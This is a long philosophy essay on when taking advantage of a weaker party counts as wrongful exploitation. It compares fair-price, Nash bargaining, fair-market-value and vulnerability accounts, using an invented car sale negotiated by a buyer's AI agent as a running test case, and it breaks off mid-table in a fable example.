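# When taking advantage of a weaker party is wrongful exploitation

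## What exploitation is, and a bargain to test theories on

In moral and political philosophy, exploitation means taking unfair advantage of another person. People bring this charge against sweatshops, payday lenders, kidney buyers and sellers who triple the price of a generator after a hurricane. In many of these cases, the supposed victim agreed to the deal and ended up better off. Much of the philosophical literature is about how such a deal could still wrong her.

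Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas both wrote about what makes an exchange just, long before "exploitation" became a name for unfair advantage-taking. That use of the word seems to date only from the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). The most famous use of the word is Karl Marx's claim that capitalists exploit workers by paying them less than the full value of what they produce. Alan Wertheimer, an American political theorist, wrote a 1996 book on exploitation that focused on ordinary transactions between consenting people, and philosophers now use several of his terms.

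"Exploit" also has a sense that carries no blame, as when a chess player exploits a hole in her opponent's defence. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, notes that dictionaries have separate entries for putting a natural resource to use and for using something meanly or unjustly for one's own profit. He also suggests that because playing on someone's weakness is typically competitive behaviour, it is generally innocent only where the competition is innocent. That seems right for chess, whose players expect their opponents to exploit their weaknesses. It helps less with a landlord and a tenant, because people disagree about whether hard bargaining between them is an innocent contest.

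Most philosophers define exploitation, in the blaming sense of the word, as unfair, so calling a deal exploitative already implies that something is wrong with it. Ferguson (2024) reports in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that most accounts trace the wrong of exploitation to unfairness, though he argues against them. Wood thinks exploitation is nearly always bad, but he denies that it is unjust by definition and argues that a fundamentally just society could be full of it.

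Even with unfairness built in, the definition leaves much unspecified. In *Exploitation*, an earlier version of the same encyclopedia entry, Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001) collect sixteen definitions from the literature. All are compatible with "taking unfair advantage", but many are incompatible with one another. Some require that the victim lose from the deal, while others allow her to gain. Some require coercion, while one allows her consent to be fully voluntary.

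Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, tested whether the word has a settled meaning. They gave about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public short stories about people buying and selling mugs, and asked how exploitative each sale was on a scale from 0 to 100. When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the great majority answered "not at all". Ratings rose when one side gained more or had a monopoly, and when a sale had both features, they rose by more than the two separate effects added together. Power that came from an earlier injustice raised ratings further, while disrespect and plain bad luck mattered much less. Philosophers and the public largely agreed. The study is evidence about how people apply a word, and people could agree on that and still be wrong about which deals deserve blame. But the results are some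 evidence against any theory based only on the division of the gains, or only on power.

### The exploiter has to gain

Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, starts from what he calls a platitude: one person exploits another when he benefits from a social relationship with her by taking advantage of her. Here, the stronger party is the side accused of exploitation, and the weaker party is the other side. The seemingly trivial requirement that the stronger party benefit rules out many cases.

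An employer who turns away an applicant because of his race discriminates against him. He does not exploit him, because he gets nothing out of the applicant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a neat pair of cases from medical training. Teachers who insult medical students abuse them, and nobody profits from the insults; a hospital that works its interns for long hours at low pay may well be exploiting them, because the hospital or its patients gain. Oppression, which means depriving people of freedoms or opportunities to which they have a right, can go either way. A slaveholder oppresses and exploits at once. A society may oppress its unemployed without anyone making use of them. (A Marxist will reply that employers do make use of them, as a threat that keeps wages down. Perhaps so, but then it is the employed whom the employers exploit.)

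Coercion and fraud are harder to distinguish from exploitation, because extortioners and swindlers usually gain too. But their gain isn't part of what makes the act coercion or fraud. Exploitation requires a gain, and it can occur without threats or lies. On Wertheimer and Zwolinski's account, coercion is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline unless she complies. A man who threatens to bomb a shopkeeper's store unless she pays him $100 a week coerces her, but a man who offers to clean it each night for the same amount does not. Someone who bullies a stranger off a park bench out of spite also coerces her, though he gains nothing. Fraud works through false belief, as when a seller winds an odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000 and sells the car for $10,000.

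Wertheimer and Zwolinski treat deals obtained by coercion or fraud as nonconsensual exploitation, and they even include the theft of a purse from a sleeping woman. Vrousalis thinks this is a mistake, because robbery is different from exploitation. The dispute matters little, since nobody needs a theory of exploitation to know what is wrong with robbery. Vrousalis's distinction between coercion and force matters more. He notes that the wind can force someone to do something but cannot coerce her. Circumstances force a person when they leave her no acceptable alternative, even if no one has threatened her.

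An exploiter need not make a net gain. If the stronger party profits unfairly from a deal and an unforeseen cost later wipes out the profit, he has still exploited the other side. It is less clear whether he must gain anything at all. Suppose a sweatshop owner drives his workers ruthlessly and the goods turn out to be worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether he has exploited them. Vrousalis would require an actual benefit, because otherwise there would be no difference between exploiting someone and merely trying to exploit her. On his view, a man who demands a million dollars to pull a drowning child out of the water, and at once withdraws the demand, has behaved exploitatively but has not exploited anyone.

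Wood also challenges the requirement that the exploiter benefit. He imagines a patriot who blackmails a collaborating official into helping to overthrow a puppet government. The patriot knows that he will die as a result. He plainly exploits the official, but he gains nothing for himself. The natural fix is to require that exploitation serve the exploiter's ends, whether or not it benefits him.

### Better off than with nothing, worse off than with a fair deal

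In the lecture slides *Exploitation in Clinical Research*, Wertheimer (2014) sorts exploitation into two types. In harmful exploitation, the stronger party benefits, while the weaker party ends up worse off and does not give valid consent. His example is a Nazi scientist who puts a prisoner in freezing water to learn how long a person can survive there. In mutually advantageous exploitation, the weaker party consents and also benefits, all things considered. His example is a driver stuck in a snow bank on a country road late at night. A passer-by who could pull the car out in two minutes offers to do it for $200.

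Wertheimer calls the harmful type a "no-brainer". The driver in the snow is a harder case, because she is glad of the rescue and would be worse off had the passer-by kept going. Some philosophers conclude that the passer-by cannot have acted worse than one who drives on, which is called the non-worseness claim. To say what the driver might complain of, we need a baseline, the situation with which a deal is compared to decide whether someone gained or lost by it. The same deal can be a gain against one baseline and a loss against another.

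Wertheimer and Zwolinski discuss a hardware store that normally sells a snow shovel for $15. After a blizzard the owner raises the price to $30, and a customer who now values a shovel at more than $30 buys one. She is better off than if she had bought nothing, but $15 worse off than if she had paid the usual price. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that in a mutually advantageous deal the exploiter does not gain at the other side's expense. Wertheimer and Zwolinski answer that in one important sense he does. Both people prefer any price in the acceptable range to no sale, but they still care which price they settle on, because each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer.

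Vrousalis makes the same point with a numerical example. Two people live off common land and have 5 units of goods each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other, who does all the work. Afterwards the owner has 100 units and the worker has 6. The worker is 1 unit better off than before, but 47 units worse off than if they had shared the new output equally, which would have given each of them 53.

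Calling the 47 units a harm relabels the puzzle without explaining it. Wertheimer and Zwolinski observe that one would still have to separate people who lose relative to both baselines from people who lose only relative to the fair one. As Vrousalis points out, the idea of harm also doesn't determine which baseline is fair. That requires something else, such as a theory of fairness or of rights. The fair baseline could be an equal split or the usual market price, and the two will often differ.

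The weaker party's desperation does not by itself make a deal exploitative either. A surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation does not exploit the patient, though she would never have agreed to it if her life had not been in danger. Wertheimer adds that lawyers, plumbers and the director of a homeless shelter all have work because other people are in trouble. He also distinguishes taking unfair advantage of someone from taking advantage of an unfairness done to her. Suppose a lawyer is unjustly dismissed from a $150,000 job, and a community college then offers him a teaching post at $30,000. The college benefits from the injustice without necessarily treating him unfairly. Even charging $200 for the rescue may be less greedy than it looks. Wertheimer imagines a professional rescuer who charges that fee but averages only $20 an hour, because he spends most of his time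 driving around in search of stranded cars.

### Terms for talking about a bargain

A reservation price is the worst price a party would accept rather than walk away. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a used television whose owner would take anything from $50 up and whose buyer would pay up to $100. The $50 gap is the surplus, the total gain the deal creates. At a price of $75 each side gets $25 of it, and at $95 the owner gets $45 and the buyer $5. Any price between the two reservation prices leaves both better off than no deal, so we can't tell how they divided the gain just from knowing that both gained.

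Reservation prices also change with people's circumstances. The encyclopedia describes a traveller who needs cash at once because someone has burgled her hotel room. Given time, she might get $1,000 for her phone. In her hurry she can find only one buyer, who will pay at most $200, and she would now accept $100. Before either makes an offer, the burglary has already changed the range within which they bargain.

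If a deal is unfair, the flaw may lie in how the parties reached it, which is procedural unfairness, or in its terms, which is substantive unfairness. The sale with the false odometer is procedurally unfair whatever the price. The buyer of the snow shovel knew everything relevant, so her complaint, if she has one, concerns the $30. Lopsided terms may not be enough by themselves. Hospital volunteers work for nothing, and it would be odd to say that the hospital exploits them, given that they freely chose to make a gift of their labour. This leads Wertheimer and Zwolinski to suggest that exploitation needs some defect in the process as well, although they allow that the defect could fall short of coercion or fraud. (Some philosophers look past the single deal altogether, to the rules and institutions behind many deals, and speak of structural exploitation.)

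Wertheimer also distinguishes the moral weight of exploitation, which is how wrong it is, from its moral force, which is what it gives others, including the state, reason to do about it. An act can be wrong even if outsiders should leave it alone, as with much offensive speech. The effects of interfering also matter. Suppose an employer would pay a worker $5.00 an hour, but the law requires $7.50. He might hire her at $7.50, or he might not hire her at all. Wertheimer thinks the law is acceptable if the employer is more likely to hire her than not, but analyzing the concept of exploitation can't show whether he is.

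### The car sale

In this invented example, a woman must sell her car by Friday to pay $1,800 in rent. Similar cars sell for $7,600. If she were in no hurry, she would accept no less than $7,400. Because only one buyer can pay in time, she would accept as little as $4,000. Below that, she would rather keep the car and miss the rent payment. The buyer would pay up to $7,800.

The buyer leaves the bargaining to an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, in this case by exchanging messages with the seller. He is its principal, the person it bargains for. The agent infers from the seller's messages that she has a deadline. It closes the deal at $4,500 without making threats or telling lies.

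| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price of similar cars | $7,600 |
| Lowest price she would accept without the deadline | $7,400 |
| Lowest price she would accept with the deadline | $4,000 |
| Highest price the buyer would pay | $7,800 |
| Agreed price | $4,500 |
| Surplus ($7,800 − $4,000) | $3,800 |
| Her share ($4,500 − $4,000) | $500 |
| The buyer's share ($7,800 − $4,500) | $3,300 |

She pays the rent and has $2,700 left over. She is $500 better off than if she had made no deal, and $3,100 worse off than if she had sold at the usual price. Without the deadline, the surplus would have been only $400, the difference between $7,400 and $7,800. The deadline added the other $3,400 by making it much worse for her not to sell, while the car was worth no more to anyone than it had been the week before.

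Did anyone wrong her? If so, the wrong might lie in the price, in her need for the money, or in the software agent's use of a deadline it had worked out from her messages. It is not obvious whether the buyer or the agent would be to blame, or whether the answer would be the same if the buyer had read the messages and haggled himself.

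## Fair-price accounts: exploitation as an unfair division of gains

The car seller's most obvious complaint is that $4,500 was too little. On a fair-price account, that complaint is central, because one party exploits another when he takes more of the gains from a deal than a fair price would give him. Defenders of such an account need a way to work out the fair price, and philosophers have been looking for one since Aristotle.

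### Aristotle and Aquinas on the just price

In *Simple requital is not identical with what is just*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how a builder and a shoemaker can trade when a house is worth so much more than a pair of shoes. He answers that the exchange must be proportional, so that the number of shoes given for a house matches the ratio of builder to shoemaker. Comparing such different things requires a common measure, which Aristotle finds in people's need for one another's work. Money serves by convention as a substitute for that need. If a house is worth five minae (a Greek unit of money) and a bed is worth one, five beds equal a house.

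This explains how to compare goods that already have prices, but not which prices are fair. It is also unclear what the ratio of a builder to a shoemaker could be, and *Aristotle on equality and market exchange* (2013) reports that the formula has no agreed meaning. Aristotle also says that the two sides should settle the rate while each still has his own goods, since otherwise one of them would get both advantages. He may be worried about bargaining power here, but the passage is too short for us to be sure.

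The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues in his *Summa Theologiae* that trade exists for the common advantage, so it should not burden one side more than the other (New Advent, *Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling*). It is therefore unjust, he says, to sell a thing for more than it is worth or to buy it for less. When a buyer is in great need, the seller may charge for any loss he would suffer by parting with the thing, even if this takes the price above its ordinary worth. If he would suffer no loss, he may not raise the price just because the buyer needs the thing badly, since that need comes from the buyer's circumstances and nobody should sell what is not his.

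Aquinas's example is a needy buyer, but he condemns underpaying as well as overcharging, so the same reasoning seems to apply to a needy seller. The man who bought the car for $4,500 got most of his gain from the seller's rent deadline, which had nothing to do with him.

Aquinas says only that the just price of a thing depends on a kind of estimate, and that small departures from it do no injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have meant the prevailing market price, a view that John Locke later stated more openly. This reading may be too simple. *Risky exchanges* (Januard 2021) separates three levels in Aquinas's thinking about price: the normative, the market and the single exchange.

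### An equal split of the surplus

A fair exchange may be an equal one, but this account has to say what should be equal. The nineteenth-century American writer Stephen Pearl Andrews thought it was labour, and held that anyone who gives more labour than he gets in return is to that extent oppressed. But an hour of skilled or unpleasant work isn't obviously the same amount of labour as an hour of easy work. Equal economic value fails as a standard because people trade when they value things differently. If someone sells an old television for $75, he would rather have the money and the buyer would rather have the television. Neither is making a mistake, and if they both valued the set at exactly $75, they would have no reason to trade.

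That leaves the division of the surplus. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical employee whose work is worth $10 an hour to her employer. She has no other options and would work for anything above the $2 an hour she needs to subsist. If the employer pays her $3, he gets $7 of the $8 surplus and she gets $1. An equal split would put her wage at $6. Many people will find the lopsided division objectionable in itself, as the survey about mug sales suggests.

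But suppose a hiker is lost in the desert and dying of thirst, and a man sells her his spare bottle of water for $1,000. The bottle is worth close to nothing to him, and she values staying alive at $1 million, so the surplus is about $1 million. She gains $999,000, or 99.9% of it, and he gains $1,000, or 0.1%. If the exploiter is whoever takes the larger share, the hiker is exploiting the man.

The equal-split view also implies that the fair price for the bottle is $500,000, so a seller who asked for $400,000 would be giving her a better deal than fairness requires.

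This result has a general explanation, which is that a party who gains a large share of the surplus is often in a weak bargaining position. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that a doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation gains less from it than the patient, whose alternative is death. The doctor can insist on a high fee because he doesn't stand to gain very much and so can easily walk away.

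The $1 million figure could be challenged because the hiker could never pay that much. Measuring her gain by what she could pay gives a more plausible result if she is poor, but not if she is rich. Suppose she has only $1,200 and no way to borrow. The surplus is then $1,200, an equal split puts the price at $600, and a seller who charges $1,000 takes 83% of the surplus, so he counts as the exploiter. But a hiker with $1 million in the bank would still count as the exploiter if she paid him $1,000 for the same bottle. Perhaps a rich hiker has less to complain of, but it is hard to believe that she is wronging the seller.

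### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a general solution to bargaining problems. It starts from what each party would get with no deal, and measures how much utility each would gain from every possible agreement. (Utility is a number that represents how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences.) The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

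(A's gain over no deal) × (B's gain over no deal)

The Stanford Encyclopedia applies this to the burgled traveller, who will sell a phone for as little as $100 to a buyer who would pay up to $200. Suppose each dollar adds the same amount of utility for both of them. At a price of $110, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 90, so the product of their gains is 900. At $130 the product is 30 × 70 = 2,100, and it peaks at $150, where it is 50 × 50 = 2,500. More generally, if the seller's reservation price is s and the buyer's is b, the product (p − s)(b − p) is largest when the price p is halfway between s and b. So when utility rises linearly with money, the Nash solution is the equal split, which puts the price of the water at $500,000.

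Nash's own argument for the solution was that no other satisfies four conditions:

- Nobody could do better without the other side doing worse.
- Changing the scale on which we measure someone's utility makes no difference to the outcome.
- Parties in identical positions gain equally.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

The political philosopher Brian Barry gave a different argument, which supposes that the two sides want an arbitrator. Each will turn down anyone whose ruling it expects to be worse than what it could get by bargaining directly, so the only arbitrator acceptable to both is one whose rulings come close to the Nash solution. This is a good argument about which arbitrator they would hire. But the stronger side accepts this arbitrator because he will give it what its strength would have won anyway, so he does not seem to be a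 judge of fairness.

The phone sale shows the difficulty. With more time, the traveller might have sold her phone for $1,000, but the Nash calculation starts from her position after the burglary and gives $150. If she had been desperate enough to accept $20, it would have given $110. Her desperation counts in the calculation as a fact about what she would accept, so it lowers the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia claims only that this price seems unfair because the pressure came from an injustice, not that every price reached under pressure is unfair.

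Need can also lower someone's share in a less obvious way. Suppose the first few dollars matter much more to the traveller than later ones, so that her gain in utility is the square root of her gain in dollars, while the buyer's is still proportional to money. The product is then largest when she gets about $33 of the $100 surplus, rather than $50. This makes sense as a prediction, because someone who badly needs the first $33 has little reason to risk the deal by holding out for more. But it seems backwards as a standard of fairness, because it gives her a smaller share on account of her need.

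People can also depart from the Nash solution without being unfair. If two people could each gain 50 units of utility and both throw away 10, they are irrational, but neither has anything to complain of.

One could keep Nash's formula but replace the traveller's actual starting point with the one she would have had without the burglary. *The Paradox of Exploitation* (Ferguson 2013) develops an account of roughly this kind, which corrects for past violations of property rights. But then the judgement of fairness rests on the theory of rights, and the formula is used only to calculate the price. In the phone case the correction leaves no deal, because without the burglary she would have held out for about $1,000, far more than this buyer would pay.

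### Wertheimer's fair market value

Wertheimer proposed that, in some cases, the fair price is what the good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where buyers and sellers know the relevant facts and are under no special pressure. He called this fair market value. Estate agents do something similar when they value a house. His definition is also close to a legal standard. *What Does “Fair Market Value” Mean for Tax Purposes* (Husseini and Penelle, 2024) quotes the American tax rule, which requires a willing buyer and a willing seller, neither "under any compulsion" and both with reasonable knowledge of the facts.

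Competition can stop sellers from charging more because a buyer is desperate. *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (Richard 2021) explains how with a version of Wertheimer's snowstorm. Joe's car is stuck, and he would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow. Jane would do the job for 50, but she is greedy and nobody else is around, so she is about to ask for 100. Then Ann drives up and offers to do it too. Unless the two women collude, each will undercut the other until the price reaches 50, the lowest that either will accept. Joe still needs the tow as much as he did before Ann arrived, but neither woman can charge him extra for that need. Competition protects ignorant people in a similar way. If a seller doesn't know what her painting is worth, a buyer who offers a tenth of its value will lose it to another who offers a fifth, who will in turn be outbid.

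In real deals, there is often a gap between the parties' reservation prices and only one person to deal with. Wertheimer's benchmark for these cases is that the parties should trade at the price they would have reached if there had been plenty of others to trade with.

The benchmark gives a sensible answer in the desert case. If several sellers had water at the same spot, a bottle would cost more than in town, since someone had to carry it there, but presumably far less than $1,000. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) describe a desert café that sells water to thirsty hikers at about the price other customers pay, and far below the most the hikers would pay. They think it would be a mistake to call this exploitation, and fair market value explains why. The benchmark also doesn't depend on wealth, so a shopkeeper can exploit a customer much richer than himself by overcharging her for a snow shovel.

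Wertheimer left open whether fair market value is a just price all things considered, and suggested only that people who trade at it may well not be exploiting each other. At that price, neither side profits from a special weakness in the other or gets more than it would have got from someone else. But market prices also depend on who owns what and how many people are poor. If past injustice has left many people in a region with no good options, the competitive wage there will be low. The wage may then be part of an injustice, even though an employer who pays it takes no special advantage of the particular woman he hires.

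Fair market value works as a principle of fair exchange only if the rules for individual deals are separate from the principles for judging institutions. Ferguson calls that view dualism and attributes it to John Rawls, the American political philosopher. G. A. Cohen and Liam Murphy reject it. If they are right, Ferguson argues, the fair market value principle fails.

### Objections to the market benchmark

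If everyone in the hypothetical market knows everything relevant, nobody can profit from knowing more than the person across the table. Yet information often costs time and money to acquire, and universities charge students for it with no obvious unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that unequal information isn't always unfair, although some ways of profiting from it are, deception above all. (Whether the better-informed side must disclose what it knows is a separate dispute.)

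The encyclopedia's examples also suggest that both the source and the degree of pressure matter. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than if she had remembered it, and that doesn't seem unfair. Our judgment changes if someone stole her lunch, or if she is starving. It changes again if she is drowning and a man wants $100,000 to save her.

The sandwich example is weaker than it looks. A forgetful customer who buys lunch at the usual price does spend money because she forgot, but Wertheimer does not object to that. The objection works only if a shopkeeper who notices that she is hungry and raises the price for her alone does nothing wrong, which is much less obvious. Still, the source of the pressure does seem to matter in other cases, and this has led some philosophers, including Hillel Steiner and John Roemer, to start with whether people's situations are just before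 they bargain.

Ferguson offers two cases in which a fair price differs from fair market value. In one, a thief steals a woman's car and sells it back to her for $10,000, exactly its market price. A fair price would be zero, or less than zero, since he also owes her for the time she went without it. In the other, a village has five butchers, one of whom spends months learning to bake. Because he is the only one who sells rolls, he can charge more than he could if the other four sold them too, and this seems fair. Wertheimer could accept both verdicts. He restricts his benchmark to certain cases, and he thinks that a fair taxi fare from the airport should cover the time the driver spent waiting for a passenger. But as Ferguson notes, we then need a wider theory of justice to determine which departures from the market price people have earned.

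Some relationships and goods have no market from which to take a price. Wertheimer himself discusses a marriage in which the wife does far too much of the housework and caring. Competition between potential husbands doesn't set fair terms for her, and Richard notes that the natural comparison is with an egalitarian marriage. Or suppose a stranger finds a child's lost drawing that the parents badly want back. The price falls to almost nothing if we imagine many people selling the same drawing, but goes as high as we like if we imagine many equally devoted parents bidding for it, and nothing about the drawing makes one of these markets the right one to imagine.

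Even where a market price exists, it may be higher than the only available buyer would pay. The traveller's phone has a market value of perhaps $1,000, but it is worth only $200 to the man in front of her, so he would lose by paying the fair price. If he walks away instead, she doesn't get the cash she needs.

A deeper objection, which Ferguson cites from the philosopher Ruth Sample, is that Wertheimer never explains why the competitive price should be the fair one. People may accept market prices as fair by convention, but that doesn't show that they are. Richard considers replying on Wertheimer's behalf that if an employer in a competitive labour market could afford a fairer wage, a rival would already have offered it, so the market wage is the fairest one available. On this account, any further rise would put somebody out of work. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient, meaning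 that nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

Richard thinks this answer fails, and the snowstorm shows one reason. If Jane is the only rescuer and charges Joe 100 denarii, that outcome is also Pareto efficient, because any lower price would leave her worse off. So efficiency can't be what makes a price of 50 fair. A defender of fair market value would do better to argue directly that at 50 nobody profits from Joe's isolation, but that is a moral claim about taking advantage, which economics can't establish.

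### The benchmarks for the car sale

The woman with the rent deadline would accept as little as $4,000 for her car, and the buyer would pay up to $7,800. Similar cars sell for $7,600.

| Benchmark | Fair price | Her gain over no deal | Buyer's gain | Her shortfall at $4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split under the deadline | $5,900 | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,400 |
| Nash, utility proportional to money | $5,900 | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,400 |
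| Nash, her utility the square root of her gain | $5,267 | $1,267 | $2,533 | $767 |
| Fair market value | $7,600 | $3,600 | $200 | $3,100 |

A price of $4,500 is too low on every benchmark, but the benchmarks lead to different conclusions about $6,500. She would then get $2,500 of the $3,800 surplus, so on the equal-split view the buyer has the complaint. On the fair-market-value view, he still owes her another $1,100.

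The deadline accounts for the $1,700 difference between $5,900 and $7,600. It lowered the least she would accept by $3,400, from $7,400 to $4,000, and an equal split lowers the price by half of any such drop. Without the deadline, the halfway point between $7,400 and $7,800 would have been $7,600, which happens to equal the market price. If this buyer had been willing to pay up to $8,200, the equal split would have been $6,100 with the deadline and $7,800 without it, while the fair market value would have stayed at $7,600.

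The $7,600 figure is also open to dispute. Paying her by Friday is a service, like the taxi driver's waiting time, and may justify a discount on the car. If several dealers competed to buy cars for immediate payment and typically paid $7,000, that might be a better benchmark, though it would still be well above $4,500.

The buyer's AI agent could estimate fair market value by collecting recent sales of similar cars and adjusting for mileage and condition. It could do this without knowing anything about the seller, before her first message arrived. It would have to decide which sales were similar enough, and whether a quick sale counts as a different good. It could not determine from any amount of sales data whether the market itself was just.

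To split the surplus equally, the agent needs to know both reservation prices. It can ask the buyer for his, but it has to infer the seller's, and she has good reason to hide it. If it guessed $5,000 instead of $4,000, it would put the fair price at $6,400. If it announced that it always split the surplus equally, she could claim she would take no less than $6,000, and an agent that believed her would pay her $6,900. The Nash solution also requires an estimate of how much each further dollar matters to her, which would be even harder to infer from her messages.

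To offer her an equal split, the agent must first find out the least she would accept, and knowing this would also let the agent offer her only $4,001.

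## Vulnerability accounts: need, dependence and domination

An AI agent that works out the lowest price the car seller would take also works out how badly she needs the money. On a fair-price account, her need matters only through its effect on the price. Many people would object instead that the buyer used her trouble to make money. Several philosophers have tried to define exploitation in these terms, and four of their accounts can be compared as sets of conditions.

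- For Robert Goodin, a political theorist writing in 1987, the stronger party exploits the weaker one when he plays for advantage in a situation where he ought to protect her. It doesn't matter how she became vulnerable.
- For Valdman (2009), in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, he wrongfully exploits her when she cannot reasonably refuse his offer and he extracts an excessive benefit from her.
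- For Jeremy Snyder, writing in 2008, he exploits her when she depends on him for her basic needs and he profits from her without doing what he reasonably can to meet them.
- For Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, he exploits her when he uses her vulnerability to enrich himself. This is a kind of domination, and it need not be unfair.

Ferguson places Goodin and Valdman among the theorists who think exploitation is wrong because it distributes benefits unfairly, since both object to taking excessive benefits from vulnerable people. He treats Vrousalis and Wood as the notable exceptions. So these philosophers disagree about whether vulnerability replaces the idea of a fair price or only determines when an unfair price is exploitative.

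### Being vulnerable to someone

Vrousalis imagines people stuck at different depths in a pit with occasional mudslides. Those lower down are in more danger, but they would be in just as much danger if nobody else were there. He calls this absolute vulnerability. Now suppose someone near the top has a rope and could easily throw it to a woman below. Whether she escapes depends on what he decides, so she is vulnerable to him in particular. Vrousalis calls this relational vulnerability. She is vulnerable to him in this way if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and cannot stop him from withholding it.

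Goodin sets similar conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, people can exploit a dependency only if the relationship is asymmetrical, the weaker party needs what the stronger party supplies, she depends on him in particular for it, and he has discretion over whether she gets it. These conditions make her exploitable, but he might still treat her well, as a surgeon does by charging a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation.

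Vrousalis objects that someone can protect a vulnerable person by exploiting him. Suppose a killer is after a man, and a factory owner can keep him safe only by hiring him on sweatshop terms. The owner does protect him, so the wrong of exploitation can't simply be a failure to protect. But Goodin has a reasonable answer. If the owner really can't offer better terms, he has no discretion over them, and it isn't clear that he does anything wrong. If he could have paid more, he protected the man from the killer but not from himself. (Vrousalis would call it exploitation either way, because he thinks a person may have no choice but to exploit someone.)

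Valdman argues that exploitation is wrong because we have a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot refuse us, or cannot reasonably do so. He denies that a broader duty not to take advantage of people's vulnerabilities fully explains the wrong. His narrower duty distinguishes the surgeon from the passer-by who charges $200 to pull a car out of the snow, because neither the patient nor the driver has a good alternative, but only the driver pays too much. However, Valdman then needs a benchmark for what counts as too much, so he faces the same difficulties as the fair-price accounts.

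He also needs to explain when a refusal would be unreasonable. *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) addresses this part of his account, focusing on the question of how vulnerable someone must be to be wrongfully exploited.

An example that Vrousalis adapts from the economist John Roemer suggests that the exploited person may not need to be very vulnerable. Two men each own a plot of land that gives them a decent living without any work. One plot is much more productive when someone works it, so its owner offers the other man a job. To use invented numbers, each plot might yield 10 units of goods on its own. The worker then produces 100 units on the better land and keeps 15, enough to make the work worthwhile, while the owner takes 85 for doing nothing. Vrousalis and Roemer both think that the owner exploits the worker, even though the worker could have lived decently without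 the job. Vrousalis uses the case against theories on which exploitation requires force, but since he defines being forced as having no reasonable or acceptable alternative, the case is equally a problem for Valdman. Vrousalis thinks that someone living on a generous basic income could be exploited in the same way.

Valdman could reply that the worker's real complaint, if he has one, is about who owns the good land. The worker would lose little by turning down the job, so he doesn't need much protection from the person offering it. This reply seems plausible, but it also implies that a customer who pays double for a snow shovel she could have managed without can't complain of being exploited.

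### How much the stronger party owes

Snyder starts from the duty of beneficence, the general duty to help people in need. This duty usually leaves us a lot of choice about whom to help and how much. He argues that some relationships make the duty more definite, so that an employer owes his workers a wage that covers their basic needs. How much the employer owes depends on how far his workers rely on him to meet those needs, and he may keep a standard of living between deficiency and luxury. Ruth Sample also appeals to basic needs, as part of a broader account of respect for persons.

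The Stanford Encyclopedia raises several difficulties for the idea that a fair deal is one that meets the parties' basic needs. Two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs. A rich woman can sell her yacht for an unfairly low price even though her needs are not at stake. It is also hard to say how much a customer should pay for an apple. Surely he doesn't have to pay enough to support the seller for a year, or even for a day if she has many other customers. How well she lives also depends on how hard she works and on the demand for apples.

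Snyder's limits on the duty help with two of these cases, since a poor trader can't reasonably afford to meet his partner's needs and the apple seller hardly depends on any one customer. The yacht case is harder. Snyder could say that the buyer treats the owner unfairly without exploiting her, and according to the encyclopedia, such cases matter less than those involving the poor. But a case can be less serious and still be exploitation. If the buyer got the yacht cheaply by taking advantage of a moment of panic, it would be natural to say that he exploited her.

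The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians objects to Snyder's appeal to relationships. A company might consider moving production to a sweatshop abroad but be unwilling to pay the wage it would owe workers there once it hired them. If the duty to pay that wage comes from the employment relationship, the company owes them nothing until it hires them, so it can avoid the duty by staying at home. That would leave the workers without even the lower wage the company would have paid. Snyder could reply that many duties work this way. Nobody has to have children, but people who have them must feed them. This shows that such a duty is possible, but it doesn't explain why hiring the workers at the lower wage would be worse than not hiring them.

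A duty to spare vulnerable people may also encourage them to take risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Ferguson presses this objection against any account that ignores how people came to be vulnerable, as Goodin's explicitly does. Suppose the car seller has the $1,800 for her rent and bets it on a horse at even odds. If she loses, she must sell her car, which has a market price of $7,600, by Friday. If the only buyer will pay $4,500, she loses $3,100 on the car as well as the $1,800, so the bet costs her $1,550 on average. If the buyer has to pay the full market price, the bet costs her nothing on average, and she has much less reason not to gamble.

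But the buyer doesn't pay for her gamble in this example, since at $7,600 he still gains $200 compared with no deal and loses only the windfall he would have made from her bad luck. The objection is stronger if he must pay more than the market price because she is poor, since he would then be covering part of her loss. So moral hazard is a more serious problem for a duty to meet people's needs than for a duty not to profit from them.

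People who cause their own trouble may lose some of this protection, but few would accept that they lose all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who jumps into the sea, regrets it at once and asks a man for rescue. Perhaps he may charge her more than if she had fallen in by accident, but it doesn't follow that he may take everything she owns. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes what people are responsible for from what consequences they should bear for their choices. A defender of Goodin can therefore accept that the woman is responsible for being in the water and still limit what the rescuer may charge.

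### Can a fair deal be exploitative?

Vrousalis thinks that rescue cases of this kind support a more radical conclusion. In his version of Aesop's fable, Ant works all summer while Grasshopper sings, and in winter Grasshopper has no shelter. Ant has three options, with benefits to each measured on the same scale:

| Ant's choice | Ant | Grasshopper |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Give shelter in return for a sweatshop contract | 12 | 2 |
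| Give shelter for free | 10 | 3 |

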